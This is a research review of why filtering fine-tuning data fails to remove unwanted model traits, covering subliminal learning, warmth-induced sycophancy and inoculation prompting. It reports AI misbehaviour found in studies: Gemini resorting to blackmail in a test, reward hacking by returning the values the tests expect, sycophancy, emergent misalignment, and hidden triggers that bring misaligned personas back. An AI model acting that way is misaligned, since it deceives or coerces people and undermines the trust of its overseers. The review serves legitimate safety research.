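Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. That makes the fine-tuning data an obvious place to filter, but filtering often worked surprisingly badly. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026, Engels and Nanda consider seven possible reasons:

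- The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
- The trait passes through unrelated data by subliminal learning.
- Some examples teach the model that it is Gemini, and it already knows from pre-training how Gemini behaves.
- The remaining answers still suggest an assistant that has the trait.
- The data don't cover the situations where the trait appears, so the model falls back on habits from pre-training.
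- Certain prompts make the model generalise strangely, however good the answers are.
- Pre-training fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

They studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning. It expressed negative emotions when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, it doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

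To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers, the team trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, with answers written by different teacher models. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused most of the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

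Next, the team used Olmo's answers for small groups of prompts and Gemini's for the rest. Doing this for the 734 of 10,000 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date removed the date confusion, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, using Olmo's answers for the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play removed the blackmail, but dropping them had almost no effect.

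A likely reason is that dropping the date prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to handle dates, so it extends what it learned from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers give it examples of another way to respond. Engels and Nanda don't know whether Gemini's other answers affect how the model handles dates because it infers a whole persona from them or because they contain milder forms of the trait.

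Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other trained models, and was the least likely to use it when it did notice. So a failure to notice probably doesn't explain the blackmail result, even though Olmo itself almost never notices the opportunity.

Blackmail was also easier to bring back than date confusion. It increased when Olmo's data included Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles. If so, filtering for blackmail would miss the role-playing that leads to it.

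These preliminary results suggest that replacing answers works better than dropping them. However, the trained models' scores tended to follow those of their teachers, so a developer who switches teachers to remove one trait may introduce another.

### Subliminal learning

A filter has least to work with when the data contain no examples of the trait at all. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can still pass from one model to another, and called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for a love of owls goes like this:

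1. Give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 998, 799, 388, and discard any answers that refer to owls.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student about animals.

The student names owls, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it also mentions them in answers to everyday questions. Researchers have also found the effect in other kinds of data, including code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that process images, where more training data from the teacher made the transfer stronger. The safety concern is that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through data that any judge would call safe.

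The effect is less reliable than the owl example suggests. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the version with a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. It failed for more complex beliefs, such as "AI is superior to humans".

### Why shared starting weights matter

Transfer is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the theory, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates, explains why. Suppose fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference for owls by changing the starting weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On a prompt about numbers, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight.

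The student also starts at $\theta_0$, so it has the same $J$. If it takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and points partly along it whenever that change affects the numbers.

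In an invented model with two weights, the first weight controls how much the model likes owls. Fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by (3, 1). If $J$ is (1, 2), the teacher's number output changes by 3 + 2 = 5. A student with $\eta = 0.1$ changes its weights by 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), so it likes owls more even though it was trained only on numbers. In a student with different starting weights, $J$ could be (−1, 2). The same difference in output would change that student's weights by (−0.5, 1), so it would like owls less.

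The guarantee covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from new weights, and that the theory does not ensure they continue in the same direction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that also covers a teacher given a system prompt. They found that telling a model it loves an animal acts much like adding a single vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference.

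According to Blank and colleagues, such a vector makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The change in the numbers depends on the particular model, so a different model can't easily recover the vector from them. This account also predicts which preferences will pass to the students. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model didn't change its preferences, and the students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either.

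### Transfer between different models

Shared starting weights help, but they aren't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that loved a particular animal. They compared them with control students whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher, and counted how many gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did:

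| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

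Chance can't explain the counts in any row, but the typical effect is small when the models don't share weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

This weakens an argument by Google DeepMind's Engels and Nanda, who took the spread of traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against subliminal learning because the two models have different starting weights. Their experiment with date prompts is better evidence against it, since answers that mentioned dates contributed far more to date confusion than other answers did.

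Rewriting the data can disrupt the hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often it used each number, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. In those models, part of the signal is in these frequencies, which shuffling does not change.

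In on-policy distillation, there is no teacher's text to filter, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues removed references to bears from the student's text, but a love of bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

### Warmth and accuracy

Rewriting the data can also introduce a trait, and a second one may come with it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with checkable answers.

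The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models', so they had also become more sycophantic.

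The Oxford team checked several other explanations:

- **Loss of ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- **Weaker safeguards.** The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
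- **Fine-tuning itself.** The team trained three of the models on the same conversations with answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

The cold models are the most important comparison because their training data used the same prompts and the same rewriter. The team acknowledges that cold answers may differ from warm ones in more than warmth, but something about the warm style seems to have caused the errors. The rewritten answers were supposed to stay accurate, and the content of 50 was checked against the originals. If the rewritten answers were accurate, the models weren't copying mistakes from the data, and the link between warmth and error must have come from what they had learned before fine-tuning.

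Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and included a version of the data that left the original answers unchanged. Models trained on this version often did as badly as those trained on the warm one. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the long training conversations and the short test questions.

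Shi and colleagues' result shows that comparing a warm model only with the untrained original can exaggerate the harm done by warmth. It doesn't explain why the Oxford team's cold models kept their accuracy after training on similar conversations. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so fine-tuning may have done more general damage. Their test could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy in Llama, which gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before training.

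Another of their experiments supports a link with warmth. They trained the models on data closer to the test questions, with answers that were either warm throughout or matched to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm towards mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They then measured honesty, meaning how often a model stuck to its own beliefs under pressure:

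| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Both datasets used the same prompts, so the difference between the last two columns must come from the answers. The firm answers may have taught the models to disagree, not only to change their tone. The gap for DeepSeek is only about nine answers out of 125.

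Some measures of sycophancy may confuse it with warmth. *FIGS* (2026) pairs equally warm replies that reach opposite conclusions, one endorsing the user's view and the other following the facts. An existing scorer flagged both as sycophantic. The Oxford study mostly avoids this problem because its questions have right answers.

### Warm answers to disagreeable users

In ordinary conversations, a warm assistant rarely has a reason to resist the user, so warmth and compliance appear together. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) tried to separate them by having GPT-4o rewrite users' messages to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, then write warm answers that calmed the situation. The source conversations contained no harmful requests or explicit refusals.

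They compared three ways of rewriting the same source conversations, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first made only the answers warmer, following the Oxford method, the second made only the users disagreeable, and the third did both. To measure harmful compliance, they gave each model 300 harmful instructions and 265 other harmful prompts, many of them designed to get around its safeguards.

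Ordinary warmth training made models comply with more harmful instructions in two of the four cases. Training on warm answers to disagreeable users reduced harmful compliance on both tests in all four models. Making only the users disagreeable also recovered much of the safety, but it didn't reliably make the models warmer.

Cheung and Yang measured warmth by how much more probable an answer $y$ becomes after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said", using the small language model GPT-2 and several such pairs of openings:

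$$W(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{friend})}{p(y \mid \text{stranger})}.$$

Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ stops long answers from scoring higher for their length alone. The average scores were:

| Model | Before training | Warm answers only | Disagreeable users only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
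| Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With both changes, every model became warmer than it was before training, though Llama and Mistral gained less than they did from ordinary warmth training. The Oxford team measured warmth with the same kind of score, and human raters confirmed that its warm models seemed warmer. But Shi and colleagues found that the score did poorly on a related task, matching people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time.

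The improvement in safety is also uncertain for some models. Only three of the eight differences from ordinary warmth training remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, two of them in Llama and none in Qwen or Mistral. The evidence was stronger when Cheung and Yang repeated the comparison with mental-health conversations, where five of eight differences remained significant after the same correction.

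Refusals are hard to count here because the scoring looked for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", which a model with a warm, calming style may use more often without refusing. In the paper's example, a user asks how to torture someone. The model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user explains further. Cheung and Yang call this a warm refusal, but the reply doesn't show what the model would do if the user did explain.

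They suggest that ordinary warmth training links warmth to compliance inside the model, and that disagreeable users weaken the link. Their activation measurements give little support to this. Ordinary warmth training also brought the directions for warmth and compliance closer to right angles than in the original models, even though it made some of those models more compliant.

The behavioural results still count against an inherent link between warmth and harmful compliance, at least in Llama, where the evidence is strongest. With only the data changed, the models could become warmer and comply less. Cheung and Yang didn't test whether warmth can also come without extra factual errors and sycophancy. The Oxford team proposed training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, and the conversations with disagreeable users come close to that. Testing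 the resulting models on the Oxford questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief, would show whether the same data also protects accuracy.

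## Separating traits by changing the training prompts

The disagreeable users in Cheung and Yang's data changed what models learned from warm answers. Inoculation prompting also changes the prompt, but it keeps the original questions and answers, so it suits data such as capitalised French answers, where a filter can't separate the two traits.

### The method and its first results

Two groups published the method independently in October 2025: Tan and colleagues, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

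1. Write a short instruction that asks for the undesired trait, such as "You always capitalize your responses."
2. Add it to the prompt of every training example, without changing the answers.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Use the finished model without the instruction.

Training therefore raises $p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, the probability of each answer with the instruction $s$ in the prompt, but users later get answers from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, without the instruction. The method works if the desired trait carries over to these answers and the undesired trait doesn't.

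Tan and colleagues tried the method on their capitalised Spanish answers. GPT-4.1 almost never used Spanish on general chat prompts after training under "You always speak in Spanish", and it never wrote in capitals after training under an instruction to capitalise. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 examples and counted the answers that showed exactly one of the traits. They used two system prompts in the tests, "You are a helpful assistant." and the same sentence followed by "Be concise.":

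| Instruction during training | English in capitals, without / with "Be concise." | Spanish in ordinary case, without / with "Be concise." |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% / 75% | 4% / 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% / 0% | 100% / 96% |

No training example contained English in all capitals or Spanish in normal case, so the model had separated two traits it had only seen together. Inoculating against Spanish separated them much less cleanly than inoculating against capitals, because it also weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1. The group doesn't know why.

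Researchers can also add the instruction to only some of the training examples. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, including the instruction to answer in Spanish with only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

Adding the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when tested without the instruction, so the instruction had limited how far the behaviour spread without preventing the models from learning it.

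Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn a useful skill this way. They trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on programming problems in which every solution was a hack that returned the exact value the one visible test expected. They added instructions to write such hacks, for example that the code should work only on the provided test case. To tell real solutions from hacks, they also ran each trained model's code on two hidden tests.

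With two of the four instructions, a model trained only on hacks solved more problems correctly than the original. When half the training solutions were correct, all four instructions led to an improvement over the original. The group suggests that the base model still learned from the hacks how to follow instructions and write valid Python. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

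In their other experiments, the effect depended on the instruction's wording. In one, they trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model praised the user and worked through the problem. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct." to the training prompts made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Training prompts that told the model to praise the user reduced its later praise but not its agreement, which suggests the effect is quite specific to what the instruction asks for.

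### Why a requested trait is learned less

Both groups explain the method in terms of the training loss. If the instruction already makes the model write in capitals, the model assigns high probability to the capitals in the training answers. They then add little to the loss, so training does little to change the model's default.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model chooses between capitals and ordinary case, with a score $u$ that gives capitals the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. An example in capitals pushes the score up by an amount proportional to

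$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\left(-\log p\right) = 1 - p.$$

If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention French, so French answers remain unlikely and the push towards French stays almost as strong.

Wichers and colleagues turned this idea into a rough formula for how common a trait will be under ordinary prompts after training:

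$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}}).$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ is the original model's rate under ordinary prompts, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is its rate with the instruction. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the target rate for training, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is removed. The formula assumes that training reaches its target.

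This example uses invented rates and a $k$ of 0.8. If the original model never writes in capitals by default but does so 95% of the time when told to, training on data that is all in capitals raises the default rate to 0 + 0.8 × (100 − 95) = 4%. If the model answers in French 2% of the time with or without that instruction, training on data that is all in French raises the rate to 2 + 0.8 × (100 − 2) = 80.4%.

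The formula also predicts that the method will fail when the instruction brings out the desired trait too. The group tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on pairs of traits. When the training answers were both playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model playful and taught it almost none of the brevity. When the answers were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction inoculated against both traits. In 32 comparisons across eight traits, $k$ was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large effects.

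A trainer can therefore compare instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one elicits the undesired trait. In four of the group's tests, this strength correlated with how well the instruction later worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth test, the base model ignored all the instructions before training and never hacked, yet the instructions still worked. With another model, Mixtral, putting an example of a hack in the prompt also elicited no hacking but was one of the better inoculations. Low surprise before training can't fully explain these cases. The model may learn to follow the instruction early in training, which would make the remaining examples less surprising, but the group didn't test this.

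Tan and colleagues have evidence that an instruction's meaning matters. In training on insecure code, an instruction mentioning that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented misalignment, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors didn't. They also trained Qwen to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The prompt kept the German from spreading to Bob, but it didn't do so without the earlier training on Alice.

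One of their results fits less well. GPT-4.1 named owls as its favourite animal about 10% of the time, and 25% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved owls. Telling GPT-4.1 during training that it loved owls prevented the rise, but so did telling it that it hated owls. Telling it that it loved birds in general did not. The group suspects that this training mainly makes the word "owl" more prominent, and that any instruction containing the word is enough to account for that change.

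Training a model on documents about a behaviour doesn't seem to substitute for an instruction in the training prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not inoculate the model against emergent misalignment from the hacking.

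### Reward hacking in production training

The most practically important result comes from reinforcement learning at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had become broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, so the researchers used training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

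MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn in pre-training to associate hacking with being misaligned, and that giving a model permission to hack interrupts this association. If they are right, the instruction weakens the link between the two traits without necessarily stopping the model from learning either one. Tan and colleagues point out that the educational version of the insecure-code dataset may work in the same way, because flawed code is unsurprising from a helpful assistant when the user has asked for it.

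The 75 to 90% reduction applies to models tested without the training instruction in their prompts, so it doesn't show how they behave under prompts that resemble that instruction. The method also worked less well when MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished training episodes, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and fine-tuned models on the edited episodes. Those models were still misaligned, especially on agentic tests.

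### How much is only a change of prompt

Inoculation can appear to work regardless of what the instruction says, because the model may learn to show the trained traits only when a fixed prompt is present. This conditionalisation would suppress desired and undesired traits alike when the prompt is absent.

The study that introduced the term tested this by repeating seven setups from the two original papers. It replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a fact about Venus, and also tried thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that no single wording was present in every example. Six of the setups gave usable results:

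| Desired / undesired trait | Irrelevant fixed prompt | Many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| French / playfulness | Weakened some traits, sometimes completely | Restored most of the French; playfulness rose slightly |
| Spanish / capitals, and the reverse | Made both traits spread more | Restored the desired trait, but the undesired one rose too |
| Bad medical advice / general misalignment | One prompt partly reduced misalignment | Restored most of the advice, but misalignment fell only slightly |
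| Insecure code / general misalignment | One prompt clearly reduced misalignment | Removed the protection against misalignment |
| Reward hacking / general misalignment | Moderately reduced misalignment | Removed most of the protection |
| Persuasiveness / toxicity | Reduced toxicity | Reduced toxicity |

In three of these setups, the "desired" trait is itself harmful and represents a narrow skill the trainer wants the model to learn. A single fixed inoculation prompt weakened both the desired and undesired traits in most setups. Rephrasing the prompt usually restored the desired trait, which suggests that conditionalisation had been suppressing it, but the undesired trait often returned too. In the Qwen experiment of Tan and colleagues, however, inoculating against capital letters did not weaken the Spanish trait, so whether the desired trait weakens must depend on details of the data or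 training.

Some instructions also fail because they ask for exactly what the dataset teaches. If every answer contains insecure code and the instruction requests insecure code, the model can already produce the training answers, so it will learn little misalignment but also little of anything else. In the formula of Wichers and colleagues, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is then close to $T_{\text{data}}$ for both traits.

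Even switching between two ordinary prompts after training can look like inoculation. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." were noticeably less misaligned than models trained and tested under the latter prompt. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model whose prompt also changes between training and testing.

The study concludes that conditionalisation explains part of the benefit in some setups, but it could not determine how much. It also concludes that inoculation mainly targets the undesired trait when it works well. The study used only one training run per setting, so the differences between individual prompts are uncertain. Wichers and colleagues averaged their results over at least five runs and found that irrelevant instructions worked poorly, which is better evidence that the content of the instruction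 matters.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

If the trait has become tied to the instruction, it should return when a user supplies that instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Some of this increase could come from the models simply obeying the instruction to be malicious, so innocent prompts are a more informative test.

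Tan and colleagues had found that even "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned under that prompt. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

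Dubiński and colleagues saw larger effects with the Hitler biography. They mixed the 90 facts with 3,000 ordinary examples and gave the questions about Hitler a distinctive answer format, which normally triggers the persona. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then asked each copy its name in that format. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated copies gave that answer at most 1% of the time. They excluded one copy, in which inoculation had failed, from the later tests.

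Adding the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. A different training instruction, asking for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Two instructions are too few to show what makes one safer than another.

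Kwon and colleagues looked for a way to predict which prompts will revive a trait. For each test prompt $t$, they recorded the inoculated model's activation $h(q,t)$ just before it began to answer question $q$, and compared it with the average activation $\mu$ on the training prompts:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big).$$

They measured this similarity on one set of questions and the model's behaviour on another. They also compared the wording of each prompt with that of the inoculation prompt, using a separate model that represents texts by their meaning. The rank correlations with how often a prompt revived the trait were:

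| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This may explain how a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait, if it puts the model in a similar internal state. An instruction not to use capitals is close in meaning and wording to one that asks for them, but it should put the model in a different state if the model processes the negation correctly. The evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet changed the activations to see whether the trait changes too. The measure could still help a developer choose which prompts to test.

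The data in these experiments differs from Anthropic's, which came from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. To see whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same instruction in the prompts. When the test prompts included the instruction too, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts that only resembled the instruction or reversed it. In similar experiments, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

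The surprise account predicts this benefit, because a model assigns high probability to its own prompted answers. The group also found more misalignment under the trigger prompts when the model assigned lower probability to the training answers.

Including written reasoning in the training data may also help, since it can explain why a wrong answer is appropriate. Under the training instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when Qwen had written the training answers without reasoning, and 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included that reasoning. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the group deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers with empty reasoning tags. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the reasoning text, such as the format or the kind of answer Qwen gives after reasoning.

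These differences make the production result more plausible, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are free of such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be easier to excuse than insecure code or a Nazi persona.

### Traits that nobody has identified in advance

A trainer has to know about a trait to write an instruction that asks for it. One group tested ways to avoid this requirement on Qwen2.5-7B. Every answer in their datasets showed a desired trait, either writing in capitals or citing sources, and half the answers also showed malice, sycophancy or made-up facts.

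When the harmful trait was known, adding the inoculation prompt to only the bad half of the training data suppressed the trait about as well as adding it to all the data, and the model kept more of its habit of writing in capitals. Limiting the prompt to the bad half made little difference to citing sources, which inoculation hardly affected anyway. Both versions also reduced spillover into other traits, such as the rise in sycophancy after training on malicious answers.

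For an unknown trait, the group had the original model answer the training questions and used a sparse autoencoder to compare its answers with those in the dataset. The procedure was:

1. Find the 200 features that are more active on the dataset's answers by the largest amounts.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it strongly.
3. Set aside the features that the desired trait or ordinary helpfulness would explain.
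4. Have the language model write an inoculation prompt from the rest.
5. Add the prompt to any example where at least three of the ten features that differ most are suspicious.

This suppressed the undesired trait in the data about as well as a prompt written by someone who already knew what the trait was. A simpler method, in which a language model read the data and flagged suspicious examples, also worked. But the automatically written prompts sometimes failed to stop spillover onto traits that the data didn't show. The features that change most describe the content of the answers, so a prompt built from them may not address what the model will infer from that content.

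The openly malicious or sycophantic answers in these datasets were also easy to find. A harder test would use training data whose effect is less obvious, such as innocuous facts that imply a dictator or dry economics that shifts a model's politics. The group trained each model once and used only 20 questions per trait. When it replaced the inoculation prompt on the bad half of the data with an irrelevant fact about bananas, that also seemed to suppress malice, but the effect weakened under a different test prompt. The inoculation prompt kept its effect on malice under both test prompts, though the answers had fewer capitals.

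### Stratified inoculation

If every training example carries the same instruction, the model gets no evidence of what to do without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues argue that this causes the method's two main failures: the model may not write in French under ordinary prompts, and it may write in capitals when a prompt only resembles the instruction. Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, supplies the missing evidence by including a few safe examples, which show only the desired trait.

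For the French data, with 5,000 training positions, it works as follows:

1. A classifier picks out examples that are almost certainly free of capitals. In the main experiments there are 250, or 5% as many as there are training positions.
2. All other examples, including doubtful ones, get the inoculation prompt, "You write every response in ALL CAPS". They fill 3,750 positions.
3. The trainer repeats the safe examples, about five times each on average, until they fill the other 1,250 positions, a quarter of the training.
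4. The safe examples get varied prompts, split evenly between four kinds: ordinary ones, such as a request to be supportive; unrelated statements, such as a fact about snow leopards; requests for the opposite, such as lower-case letters; and orders to ignore the inoculation prompt, which they quote.

The model learns to use French everywhere from the ordinary and unrelated prompts, and it learns from the reversed and quoted instructions that a prompt can mention capitals without asking for them.

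The group tested the method on five pairs of traits:

| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| French | Capitals | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Historical context | Dangerous extreme-sports advice | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Expressing confidence | Poetic style | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
| Technical terms | Risky financial advice | OLMo 2 32B |

They measured leakage under prompts that don't ask for the undesired trait, including negations, prompts on related subjects and prompts that share words or structure with the instruction. Averaged over the five pairs, with three training runs each, stratified inoculation reduced leakage to the level of a model trained entirely on clean data. It also kept more of the desired trait than ordinary inoculation. In the two harmful-advice settings, it reduced emergent misalignment further, almost to its original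 level for extreme sports and by less for finance.

To test which part of the method mattered, the group kept the examples and repetition fixed and changed only the prompts on the safe examples. Giving all of them one ordinary prompt recovered much of the desired trait and reduced leakage a little. Using all four kinds of prompt reduced leakage further, including under kinds of prompt left out of training. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of safe prompts.

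Repetition mainly reduces leakage. It doesn't reliably strengthen the desired trait, which benefits more from a larger number of different safe examples. Too much repetition can also raise leakage again. In the full version of the study, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that average leakage rose when the share of safe examples went from an intermediate level to the largest one.

### Why sorting errors matter unequally

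The classifier will make mistakes, so the group introduced errors on purpose. Putting safe examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm, but mixing examples with the undesired trait into the safe ones steadily increased leakage and also made the trait more common under neutral prompts.

At an error rate of 10% within each group, the harmless kind of error affects 375 training positions and the damaging kind only 125, so the number of examples can't explain the difference in harm. The damaging error, a French answer in capitals under an ordinary prompt, teaches the model to write in capitals by default, which the trainer wants to avoid. The harmless error is a French answer in ordinary case under the inoculation prompt, and it only teaches the model to disobey that prompt sometimes.

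A trainer should therefore treat an example as safe only when the classifier is very confident, and inoculate the rest. Mistakes about doubtful examples do less harm with stratified inoculation than with deletion, because those examples stay in the training data. However, the group's artificial errors were random. A real classifier might repeatedly miss the same mild form of sycophancy, which would consistently train the model to show it under ordinary prompts.

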